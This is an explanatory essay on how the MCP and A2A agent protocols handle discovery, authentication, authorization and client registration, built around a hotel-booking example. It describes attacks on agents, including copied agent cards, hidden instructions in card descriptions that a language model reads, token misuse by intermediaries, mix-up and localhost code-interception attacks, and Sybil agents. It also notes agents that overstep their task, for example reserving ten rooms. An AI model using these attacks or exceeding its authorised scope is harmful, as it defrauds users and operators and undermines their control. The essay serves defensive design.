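# Open and closed defaults in the protocols that connect AI agents

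## How agents connect, and what a default decides

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that pursues a goal set by a person and chooses its own steps. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, uses a similar definition. A chatbot asked about hotels in Lisbon returns a list, while an agent given the same request can compare prices, book a room and put the dates in a calendar. To do this, it must connect to software that other people run, and increasingly that software is also an agent.

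Agents connect to tools and to each other through protocols, which are shared rules for how programs exchange messages. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another. A default determines whether a stranger's agent may connect when nobody has made that decision. An open default lets the agent in, and a closed default keeps it out until someone allows it.

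### Why there are two protocols

Without a shared protocol, developers must write connecting code for every combination of agent and tool. For twenty agents and fifty tools, they would have to do this a thousand times. If all seventy programs follow one protocol, each program needs connecting code only once. Addy Osmani's *Lesson 14*, a tutorial for developers, introduces both protocols as the answer to this problem.

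The ambition to connect agents is much older than the current protocols. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) traces it from the 1990s, when researchers designed formal languages for messages between agents, through the Semantic Web, a project of the 2000s to annotate web data so that machines could interpret it. Agents of both generations stayed mostly in research prototypes and closed systems. According to the survey, the network was adequate, but the agents reasoned too poorly to be worth connecting. Language models made agents capable enough to be worth connecting. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare,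 2026) lists more than 150 organisations behind A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since August 2026.

MCP has three parties: the host, the client and the server. The host is the application a person uses, and the Agentic AI Foundation gives Claude Desktop and Cursor as examples. The server offers tools and data, and may be a program on the same computer or a remote service. The client runs inside the host and maintains the connection to one server. A typical tool takes a fixed kind of input and returns a structured result. For example, a room lookup takes dates and returns a list of free rooms.

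A2A's designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. As Ghumare describes it, the caller sees none of the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It gets an agent card, a file in which the other agent describes itself, and then a task with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". The two agents exchange messages, and the caller receives whatever the task produces as an artifact. According to A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, agents need a separate protocol because they negotiate over many turns and behave less predictably than a calculator or a database query. One system often uses both protocols, since an agent that accepts a task over A2A may call its own tools over MCP.

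### One booking, four questions

Suppose a traveller tells an AI travel agent to book three nights in Lisbon for at most €150 a night. The travel agent finds the booking agent of a hotel it has never dealt with, connects to it and hands over the task.

It first has to learn that the hotel's agent exists and what it offers, a step engineers call discovery. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three routes. The hotel can put its agent card at a standard path on its own web domain, where any program that knows the domain can fetch it. It can list the card in a registry, which is a directory of agents. Or it can give the card's details privately to partners it chooses. The hotel can also limit access partway by putting the card behind a login, and a registry can show known partners a fuller card than it shows the public. So the first thing a default decides is who can find the agent.

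The card lists the address where the travel agent should send its request and the credentials, if any, it needs. The hotel may or may not authenticate callers, meaning check who they are, and that choice determines *who can call*. The software kits that Ghumare describes serve the card and the working address separately, so the hotel can leave the card public and still require credentials from anyone who wants to book a room.

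The next step is authorization, which determines *what a caller may do*. This usually relies on an access token, a credential that the caller sends with each request and that permits only a certain set of actions, called its scope. The travel agent's token might cover checking prices and making one reservation, but not reading the guest list or cancelling other people's stays. To find a free room, the booking agent calls the hotel's reservation database, perhaps over MCP, and somebody also has to decide what the booking agent may do there.

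The last question is *who must approve the first contact*. The hotel could require an administrator to accept each new travel agent before its first call works. The traveller might want to approve an unfamiliar hotel before the travel agent deals with it. Such a rule is an approval gate, and the protocols offer little support for one. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked in five protocols for a built-in way to admit, invite or remove a member of a group of agents. They found none in MCP. Under A2A, they write, an agent "exists" by publishing its card, with no further admission step. An A2A task can pause until a person approves something, but that approval covers only one action in a task already under way.

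Timing matters for this last question. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the body that publishes internet standards, distinguishes between discovery before a task, for instance from a configuration file, and discovery during one. If discovery happens beforehand, a person can review the list of counterparties without holding up the task. If the travel agent discovers the hotel halfway through its work, a gate stops the work until somebody answers.

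| Question | An open answer at the hotel | A closed answer at the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can find the agent? | Anyone who knows the hotel's domain | Only partners who received the card privately |
| Who can call it? | Anyone, without credentials | Only callers with valid credentials |
| What may a caller do? | Everything the booking agent can do | Check prices and make one reservation |
| Who must approve the first contact? | Nobody | The hotel's administrator |

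A hotel can mix these answers, so a reader learns very little from the word "open" alone. One hotel publishes its card to the whole web and demands credentials on every call, but issues them automatically to anyone who fills in a form. Another keeps its card private but checks no credentials, so anyone who happens to find the address can get in. A third answers price queries from anybody but takes bookings only from approved partners. MCP is an "open protocol" in an unrelated sense, which is that anyone may read the specification and build on it. A company can still run MCP without giving any outsider access.

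The answers partly depend on each other, though. A hotel that does not check who is calling can set only one limit for all callers, and it cannot enforce an allowlist, a list of the parties that may connect. The consequences of an answer also depend on the setting. Gradient Institute distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no governing body. A booking agent that accepts calls without credentials is a smaller problem on a hotel chain's internal network than on the public internet.

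### Four places where somebody sets the default

The specification comes first. It sets out what software must do to count as MCP or A2A software, and it can require a check, recommend it or leave it out. Authorization is optional in MCP.

Few developers build from the specification alone. Most start from a software kit and its sample code, which have their own defaults. The JavaScript sample in Ghumare's guide starts an A2A server with a setting named "noAuthentication". In the documentation of another kit, KavachOS, the function that checks the caller is described as "Optional, omit to allow unauthenticated calls." Both are normal in code for a first trial on a developer's own machine, but they become a problem if the hotel's developer copies the sample, changes the name and the skills, and puts the result on the internet.

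The finished product is a third place where a default can be set. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) description of its architecture, the host application controls which connections to permit, enforces consent and handles the user's decisions. The company that makes the host decides how it does this. Two hosts could both follow the protocol, with one asking the traveller before every tool call and the other asking once, at installation.

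Registries also set defaults through their requirements for listing an agent and their rules on who can search. A2A has no standard registry, so each operator makes its own rules. According to Kang and Diponegoro, the registry in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, has search, access rules and logs but doesn't check that an agent has the abilities listed on its card. A registry governs only the traffic that passes through it. If the hotel's agent answers at a public address, removing it from the registry makes it harder to find but doesn't block calls to it.

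How the hotel's agent responds when a stranger calls depends on all of these together, and on whether the hotel changes anything. A strict kit can block access that the specification leaves open, and a carelessly built product can then allow it again.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Both protocols have adopted the capitalised words that specifications use to show how strict each requirement is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may ignore for valid reasons, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY, or OPTIONAL, leaves the choice to the implementer. A program that ignores a MUST does not conform to the specification, but it may still run perfectly well.

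An optional safeguard works as an open default because if nobody does anything, the safeguard is absent and the software still conforms. A second reason is that Bradner's definition requires software that includes an option to be ready to work with software that lacks it, except for the feature the option provides. The exception lets a hotel that checks tokens refuse callers without one. But a travel agent that supports authorization must expect to meet hotels that do not, and it cannot treat the missing check as a sign that something is wrong.

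The Model Context Protocol, for example, makes authorization optional and introduces its authorization rules with the words "When supported". Many of those rules are strict, such as the requirement that a server MUST check that a token was issued for that server and no other. But they bind only developers who have chosen to implement authorization, so a developer who never considered it breaks none of them. Similarly, an early version of the A2A specification required a server to authenticate every request according to the requirements on its own card, so the card's author decided how much the server had to check.

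The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is lower-case, and the document gives the word its defined force only in capitals. Leiba (2017) settled in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* that lower-case words keep their ordinary English meaning and that text without capitals can still be binding. The consent sentence therefore still has meaning, but a company can dispute how far it applies. According to the overview, MCP also cannot enforce principles like this one at the protocol level. The Model Context Protocol (2026) page on tools uses a capitalized "SHOULD", which recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

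Bradner warned that most implementers would lack the experience of the people who wrote the specification, and asked authors to explain what happens to security when someone skips a recommendation. This is probably the most important line in the document for defaults, because a SHOULD is useful when a developer reads it and thinks about it, and a default takes effect when no developer has done so.

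### Five kinds of misbehaving agent

Here, an agent misbehaves when it acts against the interests of those it deals with. Its owner may have designed it to do so, an attacker may have taken it over, or it may go beyond its task. Five cases need separate names because a rule that stops one can be useless against another.

An unknown outsider is an agent the other side knows nothing about. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches the web for the best price on materials and meets a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious, with no way to verify who is behind it. The outsider may be harmless, but the other side cannot tell, and it has nobody to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

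The second part of Ghumare's guide describes "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that the traveller's booking and payment details go to the attacker. A false card can also carry hidden instructions in its descriptions, which the travel agent's language model then reads. A cryptographic signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it since the key's owner signed it, but not that the owner is trustworthy.

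An agent can pass every admission check and still overstep its task. Suppose a hotel knows a travel agent, has approved it and has given it a valid token. The travel agent might then reserve ten rooms to be sure of getting one, even if no one intended it to. Gradient Institute describes a gap between specification and execution, in which an agent may depart from its instructions while it runs or interpret a vague instruction in a way its owner never meant.

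When a task passes through several agents, an intermediary can misuse the credentials it receives. The traveller authorises the travel agent, which passes the job to a booking agent, which passes the payment to a third agent. Ghumare points out that if the traveller's credential is included in the messages, every agent in the chain can read it. Any of them can then use it for something else. MCP's authorization rules forbid servers to accept or pass on tokens meant for other services, but the rules apply only where authorization is in use.

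Finally, cheap or copied agents can cause harm through their numbers. One operator might start a thousand agents that each hold a hotel room they will never pay for. Gradient Institute describes another case, in which a malicious agent registers several identities and has them endorse each other in a reputation system to win the trust of an agent that relies on the scores. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Each copy may hold valid credentials and stay within its scope, so a hotel that judges agents one at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them.

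## What MCP requires before a client may connect

No revision of MCP has required a server to check its callers, but its maintainers have added rules for servers that choose to do so. There were no such rules in November 2024, and by July 2026 they filled several long pages.

### Five revisions in under two years

MCP identifies its revisions by date. The first, of 5 November 2024, set no rules for authentication or authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) placed both outside the core specification and allowed clients and servers to negotiate their own arrangements. Few servers at the time needed to keep out unknown clients. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own machines.

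The revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth lets a person give one application access to their account at another service without sharing their password, as when they click "Connect your calendar". The same revision recommended that clients be able to register automatically with servers they had never connected to. Model Context Protocol called this "crucial for MCP", because clients cannot know all possible servers in advance and manual registration would inconvenience users.

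In June 2025 the maintainers separated issuing tokens from accepting them, two jobs that one program had often done. An authorization server, which may belong to someone else, now issues the tokens, and the MCP server only accepts them. MCP also began to require clients to name the server they want a token for, so that malicious servers could not obtain tokens meant for others. For example, one authorization server might issue tokens for both a hotel and a malicious map service. If a token doesn't name its destination, the map service can take the token a client sends it and use it on the hotel's server.

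The November 2025 revision added the Client ID Metadata Document, which unknown clients can use to identify themselves. It also let servers request further permissions one step at a time.

The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, tightened the existing rules. Clients must now check which authorization server a reply came from and may not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. The maintainers also deprecated the automatic registration they had recommended in March 2025. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that the revision did not introduce a new kind of authorization. OAuth deployments had used these checks for years, and the checks matter more in MCP because one client may deal with many servers and authorization servers.

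A new revision doesn't change the servers already running. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. The current text also allows a server that supports early clients to treat a request without a version number as following the March 2025 revision. Brennenstuhl, in *Agent authorization, on the record*, has begun to track 39 public servers against 23 of the July requirements, though about a third of the entries were still empty in early November 2026.

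### Authorization is still optional

The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", as do the revisions of March, June and November 2025. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) incorrectly reported in June that the then-upcoming revision "mandates OAuth 2.1".

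Like the token checks, the rule that MCP servers MUST publish a file pointing to their authorization server applies only to servers that support authorization. It is easy to misread because the page is full of absolute requirements, and this one seems to cover every MCP server when read alone.

Even for developers who support authorization, MCP's authorization page only recommends the method it describes. Implementations that work over the web SHOULD conform, so a hotel that gives each partner a fixed password for its MCP server departs from a recommendation but does not violate an absolute rule.

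Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers connections over the web, contains the closest thing to a general requirement, a security rule that servers SHOULD implement "proper authentication for all connections". This is also a recommendation, and the rules do not define "proper". Finding out how many operators follow it requires internet scans.

The same list has one MUST that applies to every web-based server, with or without authorization. The server must refuse any request whose "Origin" header is invalid. Browsers attach this header to many requests to identify the website that caused them. The rule blocks an attack called DNS rebinding, in which a hostile website uses a visitor's browser to reach an MCP server on the visitor's computer. It does little against a stranger's agent, because an ordinary program can omit the header and the rule covers only requests that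 include it.

### From the first request to a usable token

Suppose a hotel runs a remote MCP server with one tool that lists available rooms and another that books them. The hotel has chosen to support authorization. A traveller pastes the server's address into an AI application, and the application's client tries to connect.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server replies with the status code 401, meaning that it requires authorization, and gives the address of a metadata file. It should also name the scope the request needs, here permission to list rooms.
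2. The client fetches the file, which lists at least one authorization server. The client chooses one and fetches that server's own metadata to find where to send the traveller and where to ask for tokens.
3. The client obtains a client ID, the name under which the authorization server will recognise it. This step is client registration.
4. The client opens the traveller's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains the client ID, the scope and the address of the hotel's MCP server. The traveller logs in, sees which application is asking, and approves or refuses.
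5. After approval, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The hotel's server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server. If the token fails, the client gets another 401.
7. The traveller now asks to book a room, and the token covers only listing. The server should reply with 403, meaning insufficient permission, and name the missing scope. The client returns to the authorization server for a broader token and tries again.

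Several of the stricter rules protect the code in step 5, which a thief could try to redeem. The client creates a secret at the start and sends only a scrambled form of it with the first request. It reveals the secret when it redeems the code, so a thief who has only the code can't redeem it. If the authorization server's metadata doesn't show support for this method, the client MUST refuse to continue, which makes this a properly closed default.

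The new check on where a reply came from is less strict. It guards against mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorization server tries to make a client send it a code that an honest server issued. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes these attacks as more likely in MCP than elsewhere because one client typically connects to many servers. The client now records which authorization server it expects a reply from and compares that server's name with the name in the reply. But the specification says only that authorization servers SHOULD include their name, and if a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

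An MCP server that calls another service cannot pass on the token it received from the client. If the hotel's MCP server needs a payment service, for example, it must get a separate token for that service. Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that the payment service might otherwise trust the traveller's token as if the hotel's server had already validated it.

How much permission a client requests also depends on a default. The client should request the scope named in the 401 reply or, if none is named, every scope in the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's stated reason, in November 2025, was that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose among a particular server's scopes, so the authorization server and the user can decide during consent. The published list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use. If a hotel lists every scope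 and names none in its 401 reply, it will receive requests for all of them, and the only limit may then be how carefully the traveller reads the consent screen.

Scopes also accumulate. When a client asks for more permission under step 7, it combines the new scopes with those it requested earlier, so that it can still list rooms once it is allowed to book them. This is sensible for a long task, but it usually leaves the client with a broader token than it started with.

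The flow leaves two things open. The specification does not cover the inner workings of the authorization server, so the hotel decides who can have an account. If anyone with an email address can open one, a stranger's agent can complete all seven steps and get in. The traveller gives the consent in step 4, and no step requires the hotel's administrator to approve a new client. However, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an optional extension that lets a company approve connections for all its staff through its login system.

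An agent that acts on its own behalf rather than a user's doesn't reach a consent screen. It can use a form of OAuth in which the application presents its own credentials. The March 2025 revision gave the example of an agent that checks a shop's inventory.

### Servers on the user's own machine

All of this applies to servers that a client reaches over the web. MCP also has a local transport called stdio, in which the host application starts the server as a program on the same computer. The two exchange messages through standard input and output, the channels that operating systems provide between a program and whatever launched it. According to Agentic AI Foundation (2026), MCP was originally designed for this setting, where a single application, such as Claude Desktop, communicates with a local process.

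Under the specification, these servers SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth rules and should instead retrieve credentials "from the environment", which usually means settings that the user or the host supplies when the program starts. A local server for the hotel's booking system might read that system's password from such a setting.

The difference makes sense given who can call each server. A stdio server has no web address, and only the application that launched it can call it. A browser login would check the identity of somebody who is already using the computer.

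The risk comes mostly from the server, a stranger's program that the user has installed and that may be able to read any file the user can. A token check by the server would not limit that access, so the decision that matters is whether to install the program.

A local server can also use the web transport, and other programs may then be able to reach it. Model Context Protocol recommends that such a server listen only on localhost, the computer's internal address. A developer who lets it listen on all network connections can expose a private tool to the office network or the internet.

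### Three ways to register a client

Registration has a security purpose. Before an authorization server can show a consent screen, it needs a client name to display and a redirect address to which it will send the authorization code. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a malicious client that calls itself Claude Desktop. If the authorization server accepts that name as genuine, the user may grant access to the malicious client, thinking it is the real Claude Desktop.

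The specification gives a client three ways to register. A client that supports all three should first use pre-registration if it already has an ID for that server, then try a Client ID Metadata Document, then Dynamic Client Registration. If none works, the client asks the user to type in the details.

| | Pre-registration | Client ID Metadata Document | Dynamic Client Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
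| How the client gets an ID | Its developer or user registers it by hand | It uses the web address of a file that describes it | It sends a description and receives an ID |
| Who must act before first contact | Developer or user, for each authorization server | The developer, once | Nobody |
| What the authorization server can go on | Whatever it asks for at registration | The domain and the file's contents | The client's own statements |
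| Status since July 2026 | Clients SHOULD support it | Clients and authorization servers SHOULD support it | MAY, deprecated |

With pre-registration, a developer or user registers the client with the server before it first connects. This works well for, say, a hotel with ten known partners. In *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, Carleton and Parecki (2025) rejected it as a general requirement because developers may ship a client before a server exists, and users who register clients themselves have to manage credentials by hand.

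At the other extreme, Dynamic Client Registration involves no human. The client sends its name and redirect address to an open registration page and gets an ID back. Operators of authorization servers found this hard to run. Each installation of an application typically gets its own ID, so one person who uses Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and a Mac creates two records, and an administrator may see hundreds or thousands of entries for a single product. Anyone can write to the database, which exposes the server to denial-of-service attacks. The server also has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired, and the consent screen shows whatever name the client sends.

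It still works, but the maintainers plan to remove it in a future version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Their new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so it should remain in the specification until at least July 2027.

A Client ID Metadata Document lets a client connect without registering first, so the authorization server doesn't need a database of clients. The developer publishes a small file at an HTTPS address, and every copy of the application uses that address as its client ID. The file lists the application's name and its permitted redirect addresses. When a client presents the ID, the authorization server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly and that the redirect address is on the list.

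This is also where an operator can choose between open and closed. Carleton and Parecki distinguish "open servers", which accept any client with an HTTPS address, from "protected servers", which accept only trusted domains or particular clients. The hotel could admit any application, or only those whose files are on the domains of three travel companies. The clients need no changes either way. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol listed intermediate policies, such as reputation checks on unknown domains and restrictions on very new ones.

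If the operator sets no policy, an authorization server that supports these files will accept one from any domain. Carleton and Parecki's diagram of the process includes a check that the domain is allowed, but the corresponding diagram in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* labels that check "Optional", and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) lists domain policies as a MAY. I would call this an open default, though the optional check gives operators a convenient place to close it.

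An operator can also close this method to unapproved applications. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the draft standard behind the method, allows an authorization server to register chosen addresses in advance and ignore all others. Parecki and Smith expect this to be common in companies that want to admit each application explicitly.

When Carleton and Parecki proposed the method, they listed its immaturity as a risk, and the social network Bluesky was the only platform they could name that had implemented it. The standard was still a draft in November 2026, and parts of it no longer match MCP's rules. For example, the November draft requires an authorization server to name itself in its reply, while MCP's July rules only recommend it.

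### What control of a domain proves

A valid metadata document proves that whoever controls its web address published the name and redirect addresses in it. This helps protect web applications from impersonation. An impostor can present the real application's address as its own client ID, but the authorization server will send the authorization code only to a redirect address listed in the document, so the impostor doesn't receive it.

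The impostor can instead register a new domain and publish a file that says "Claude Desktop". The file is valid, and only the domain reveals the deception. Authorization servers therefore MUST show the hostname of the redirect address during authorization. Parecki and Smith suggest further measures, such as an extra warning for the first 100 people who authorize a client. An allowlist stops this attack more reliably than a warning because it doesn't depend on the user noticing an unfamiliar name.

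Desktop applications are harder. They often receive the code at a localhost address, and any program on the user's computer may be able to listen there. An attacker who gets the user to run a malicious program can proceed as follows:

- The program presents the real application's web address as its client ID.
- It listens on the localhost port to which the code will come.
- The user sees the real application's name, approves, and the malicious program receives the code.

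The authorization server has fetched a genuine file from a genuine domain, so a domain allowlist doesn't help. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that their method shares this weakness with Dynamic Client Registration. The specification recommends additional warnings for clients that use only localhost.

Cryptographic keys allow a stronger check. The developer publishes a public key in the file, and the client proves that it holds the matching private key. A web service can do this easily, but a desktop application cannot keep a secret from the person whose computer it runs on. Its developer would need a separate service that signs short-lived statements for each genuine copy, and Carleton and Parecki note that an attacker might still relay requests to that service. The default is again the weaker option, because Parecki and Smith's draft requires the authorization server to assume there is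 no method of authentication if the file mentions none.

Control of a domain can also pass to someone else. If a travel company lets its domain expire, the next owner can assume the identity of the company's application. A developer can also change the file, including the name and redirect addresses, after users have approved the application. Parecki and Smith leave it to each authorization server whether to cancel earlier approvals when this happens.

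For misbehaving agents, I think the most important limit is that domain control gives the hotel no evidence about how an agent will behave. The client ID identifies an application, and all copies of that application share it. The file only has to contain the ID, the name and the redirect addresses, so the hotel may learn nothing about which language model the application uses, what instructions the model has received or how carefully it follows them. A copy of a travel company's agent that reserves ten rooms to get one has the same client ID as a copy that reserves a single room. Domain control does give the hotel somebody to complain to and something to block.

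### What the official registry checks

Client registration protects the server, but the traveller needs to know whether a server presented as the hotel's really belongs to the hotel. The official MCP Registry helps with part of this. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes it as a central directory of publicly accessible servers, backed by Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft among others, and still labels it a preview.

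Before listing a server, the registry checks that the publisher controls its name, which is tied to a GitHub account or a web domain. For example, according to the registry's documentation on pkg.go.dev, only someone logged in to GitHub as domdomegg, or an automated job in that user's projects, can publish a name that starts with "io.github.domdomegg". For a name based on a domain, the publisher must prove control through the domain's DNS records or website. If an entry points to downloadable software, the registry also verifies that the publisher owns the package, as Model Context Protocol describes for container images. The server or its installation package must be open to the public.

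The MCP Registry does not inspect the code of the servers it lists, and leaves security scanning to the sites that host the software and the marketplaces that reuse its listings. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers will remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all, but they will keep servers with known security vulnerabilities.

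So a listing under the hotel's domain is decent evidence that the hotel published it, but not that the server is safe. The maintainers intend host applications to get their lists from marketplaces and other registries that can add their own checks, rather than directly from the official registry. Anthropic's directory for Claude, to which developers submit their servers, had more than 950 entries in July 2026. A user can also skip every directory and paste a server's address into a client, which Model Context Protocol describes as a common pattern.

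## What A2A and other agent-to-agent protocols require

An A2A agent is open to any caller unless its operator decides otherwise, because the server only has to apply the authentication requirements on its own agent card, and a card with no requirements is valid. This was true in earlier versions and remains true in version 1.0, even though 1.0 requires a server to authenticate every request. A2A looks stricter than MCP because its rules never describe authentication as optional.

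### From the card to the task

Suppose the Lisbon hotel runs its booking agent over A2A, and the travel agent knows only the hotel's domain. Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, their first contact goes as follows:

1. The travel agent fetches the hotel's card from a fixed path on the domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`.
2. The card lists one or more interfaces, each with a web address, a message format and a protocol version. The travel agent picks the first one it supports.
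3. The travel agent reads which credentials the hotel requires. A2A supports API keys, ordinary web authentication such as a password or token, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.
4. The travel agent gets the credentials "out-of-band", meaning through some process outside A2A. The hotel might email a key to each approved partner, or run a sign-up page that gives one to anybody.
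5. The travel agent sends its request with the credentials and the protocol version. The server checks the credentials.
6. The booking agent answers a simple question with a message. For anything longer it creates a task, and by default it replies only when the task has ended or needs something from the caller.

Step 4 is the main difference from MCP, which describes in detail how an unknown client can register and obtain a token. A2A leaves this to the hotel. If the travel agent discovers the hotel halfway through a job, it can read the card immediately but may be unable to continue, because A2A doesn't define a way to obtain a key.

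How closed this makes the hotel depends on who issues the credentials. In the specification's sample card, callers log in through Google, which anyone with a Google account can do. The login identifies the caller, but the server still has to decide whether that caller may book a room.

The booking agent may also need more authorization during a task, for example to charge a card. It then pauses the task, and the travel agent can pass the request up to whoever gave it the job. By default, the new credential must reach the booking agent outside A2A, so that the agents in between never see it. If the parties agree to send it through those agents, the specification recommends a credential that only the booking agent can use.

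### The line that closes the agent

The hotel's card might look like this. The first eight entries are compulsory and the last two are optional.

```json
{
  "name": "Hotel Booking Agent",
  "description": "Quotes room prices and takes reservations.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agent.hotel.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
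  }],
  "capabilities": {},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "book-room",
    "name": "Book a room",
    "description": "Reserves a room for the dates given.",
    "tags": ["hotel"]
  }],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerToken": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [{ "partnerToken": [] }]
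}
```

The last entry, `securityRequirements`, closes the agent by requiring callers to present a credential. The entry above it only describes a kind of credential, here a token that the hotel gives its partners. If the hotel deletes the last entry, the card still describes the token, but callers don't have to present it. The card is still valid if the hotel deletes both entries, and callers then need no credentials. None of the three sample cards in Ghumare's guide contains either entry.

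A developer who copies the specification's sample card can also get this wrong, because the card uses "security" where the specification's list of fields has "securityRequirements". A2A software should ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so a travel agent might treat the copied card as requiring no authentication and call without a token.

The card is only a description, and the hotel's server has to enforce it.

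### What the server must check, and what the operator decides

The specification sets several absolute rules for handling a request. The server must:

- authenticate the caller against the card's requirements;
- check that this caller may perform this operation;
- limit the results to what the caller may see, even if the caller asked for everything;
- make these checks before any database query that could reveal the existence of a hidden record.

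If a hotel's server follows A2A's authorization requirements, one travel agent cannot list another's bookings. This works only if callers authenticate, because the server has no other reliable way to tell the agents apart.

The operator decides the rest of authorization and can base it on the user, the user's role, the customer organisation or anything else. A2A has no rule on how many rooms a caller may reserve. It recommends rate limits, a way to revoke credentials, and monitoring for unusual patterns such as rapid task creation, but an agent without any of these still conforms.

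An operator can set a separate requirement for each skill on the card. For example, a hotel could answer price queries from anyone but take bookings only from partners. These requirements are hard to enforce because an A2A request contains a message, often in ordinary language, and no standard field that names the skill. The server has to infer which skill the request needs before it can apply the right requirement, and if it uses a language model to do this, a caller may be able to mislead the model.

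A caller can also ask the hotel to send progress updates to a web address the caller chooses, and a malicious caller could give an address inside the hotel's own network. The specification recommends that agents refuse private addresses. Sending these updates is one of A2A's few closed defaults, because the feature is off unless the card declares it.

### Signed cards and fuller cards

The operator MAY sign the card. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists signature verification among the changes in that version. Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or in a different order, which would change the signature, so the signer first converts the card to a standard form. The signer removes the signatures and some entries that only repeat default values, sorts the rest by name, deletes unnecessary spaces, and signs the result with a private key. The client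 converts the card in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The check is only as reliable as the client's source for that public key. A signature has to identify its key and may include a link for downloading it. An attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one with their own key and link to that key, so the client needs to know in advance which keys belong to the hotel. The specification allows clients to keep a list of trusted keys but doesn't require them to.

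An attacker can also delete a card's signature. Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but unsigned cards are valid, and a client that accepts them will not detect the deletion. Signatures work as a closed default only if developers make their clients reject every unsigned card.

The hotel can also keep a fuller card for callers who have authenticated. It might show its group-booking skill only to known agencies, or show different agencies different skills. This card is optional, but a hotel that offers it must authenticate everyone who requests it, using a method listed on the public card. A shortened Python sample in Ghumare's guide enables the fuller card but lists no authentication method, so a caller has no declared way to get it. The specification also advises against putting secrets such as internal addresses in the fuller card, since a caller might leak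 them.

### Three ways to find a card

A server must make its card available, but not necessarily to everyone. An operator can conform to the specification by publishing the card at the fixed address, listing it in a curated registry or configuring clients with it directly.

The fixed address is the most open, because anyone who knows or guesses the domain can fetch the card. An operator can still restrict access. Corti, a healthcare AI company, serves its cards at the standard location but requires a token and a customer identifier to read them, according to its *Agent cards*. Ghumare advises against this because new clients can't discover an agent whose card they can't fetch, but a company that wants to deal only with existing customers may intend that.

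A curated registry can be open, like a public marketplace, or closed, like one team's private catalogue, depending on who runs it. Somebody has to maintain it, and client developers may have to write separate code for each registry. In 2025, A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* mentioned a standard way to query registries as a possible future project. As of a March 2026 copy of its guide, A2A Project still had no such standard.

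Direct configuration is the most closed of these routes. A developer writes the hotel's card or its address into the travel agent's settings. This works well for a fixed set of partners, but somebody may have to update the settings when the card changes, and the travel agent can't find a new hotel by itself.

None of these routes controls who can call, so a hotel that shares its card only with partners still needs the security entries.

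### Identity without prior arrangement

A2A defines no way for an unknown agent to get credentials after reading another agent's card. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), developed by an open-source community, lets agents verify each other without any earlier contact. It uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a web standard for identities that their owners control with cryptographic keys (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*). Each DID leads to a document that contains the owner's public keys. In ANP's version, did:wba, this document is stored on an ordinary web server.

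*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the handshake. The travel agent signs its first request and includes its DID. The hotel's server fetches the DID document, checks the signature and returns a time-limited access token, which the travel agent uses for later requests. The handshake requires neither an account nor an authorization server.

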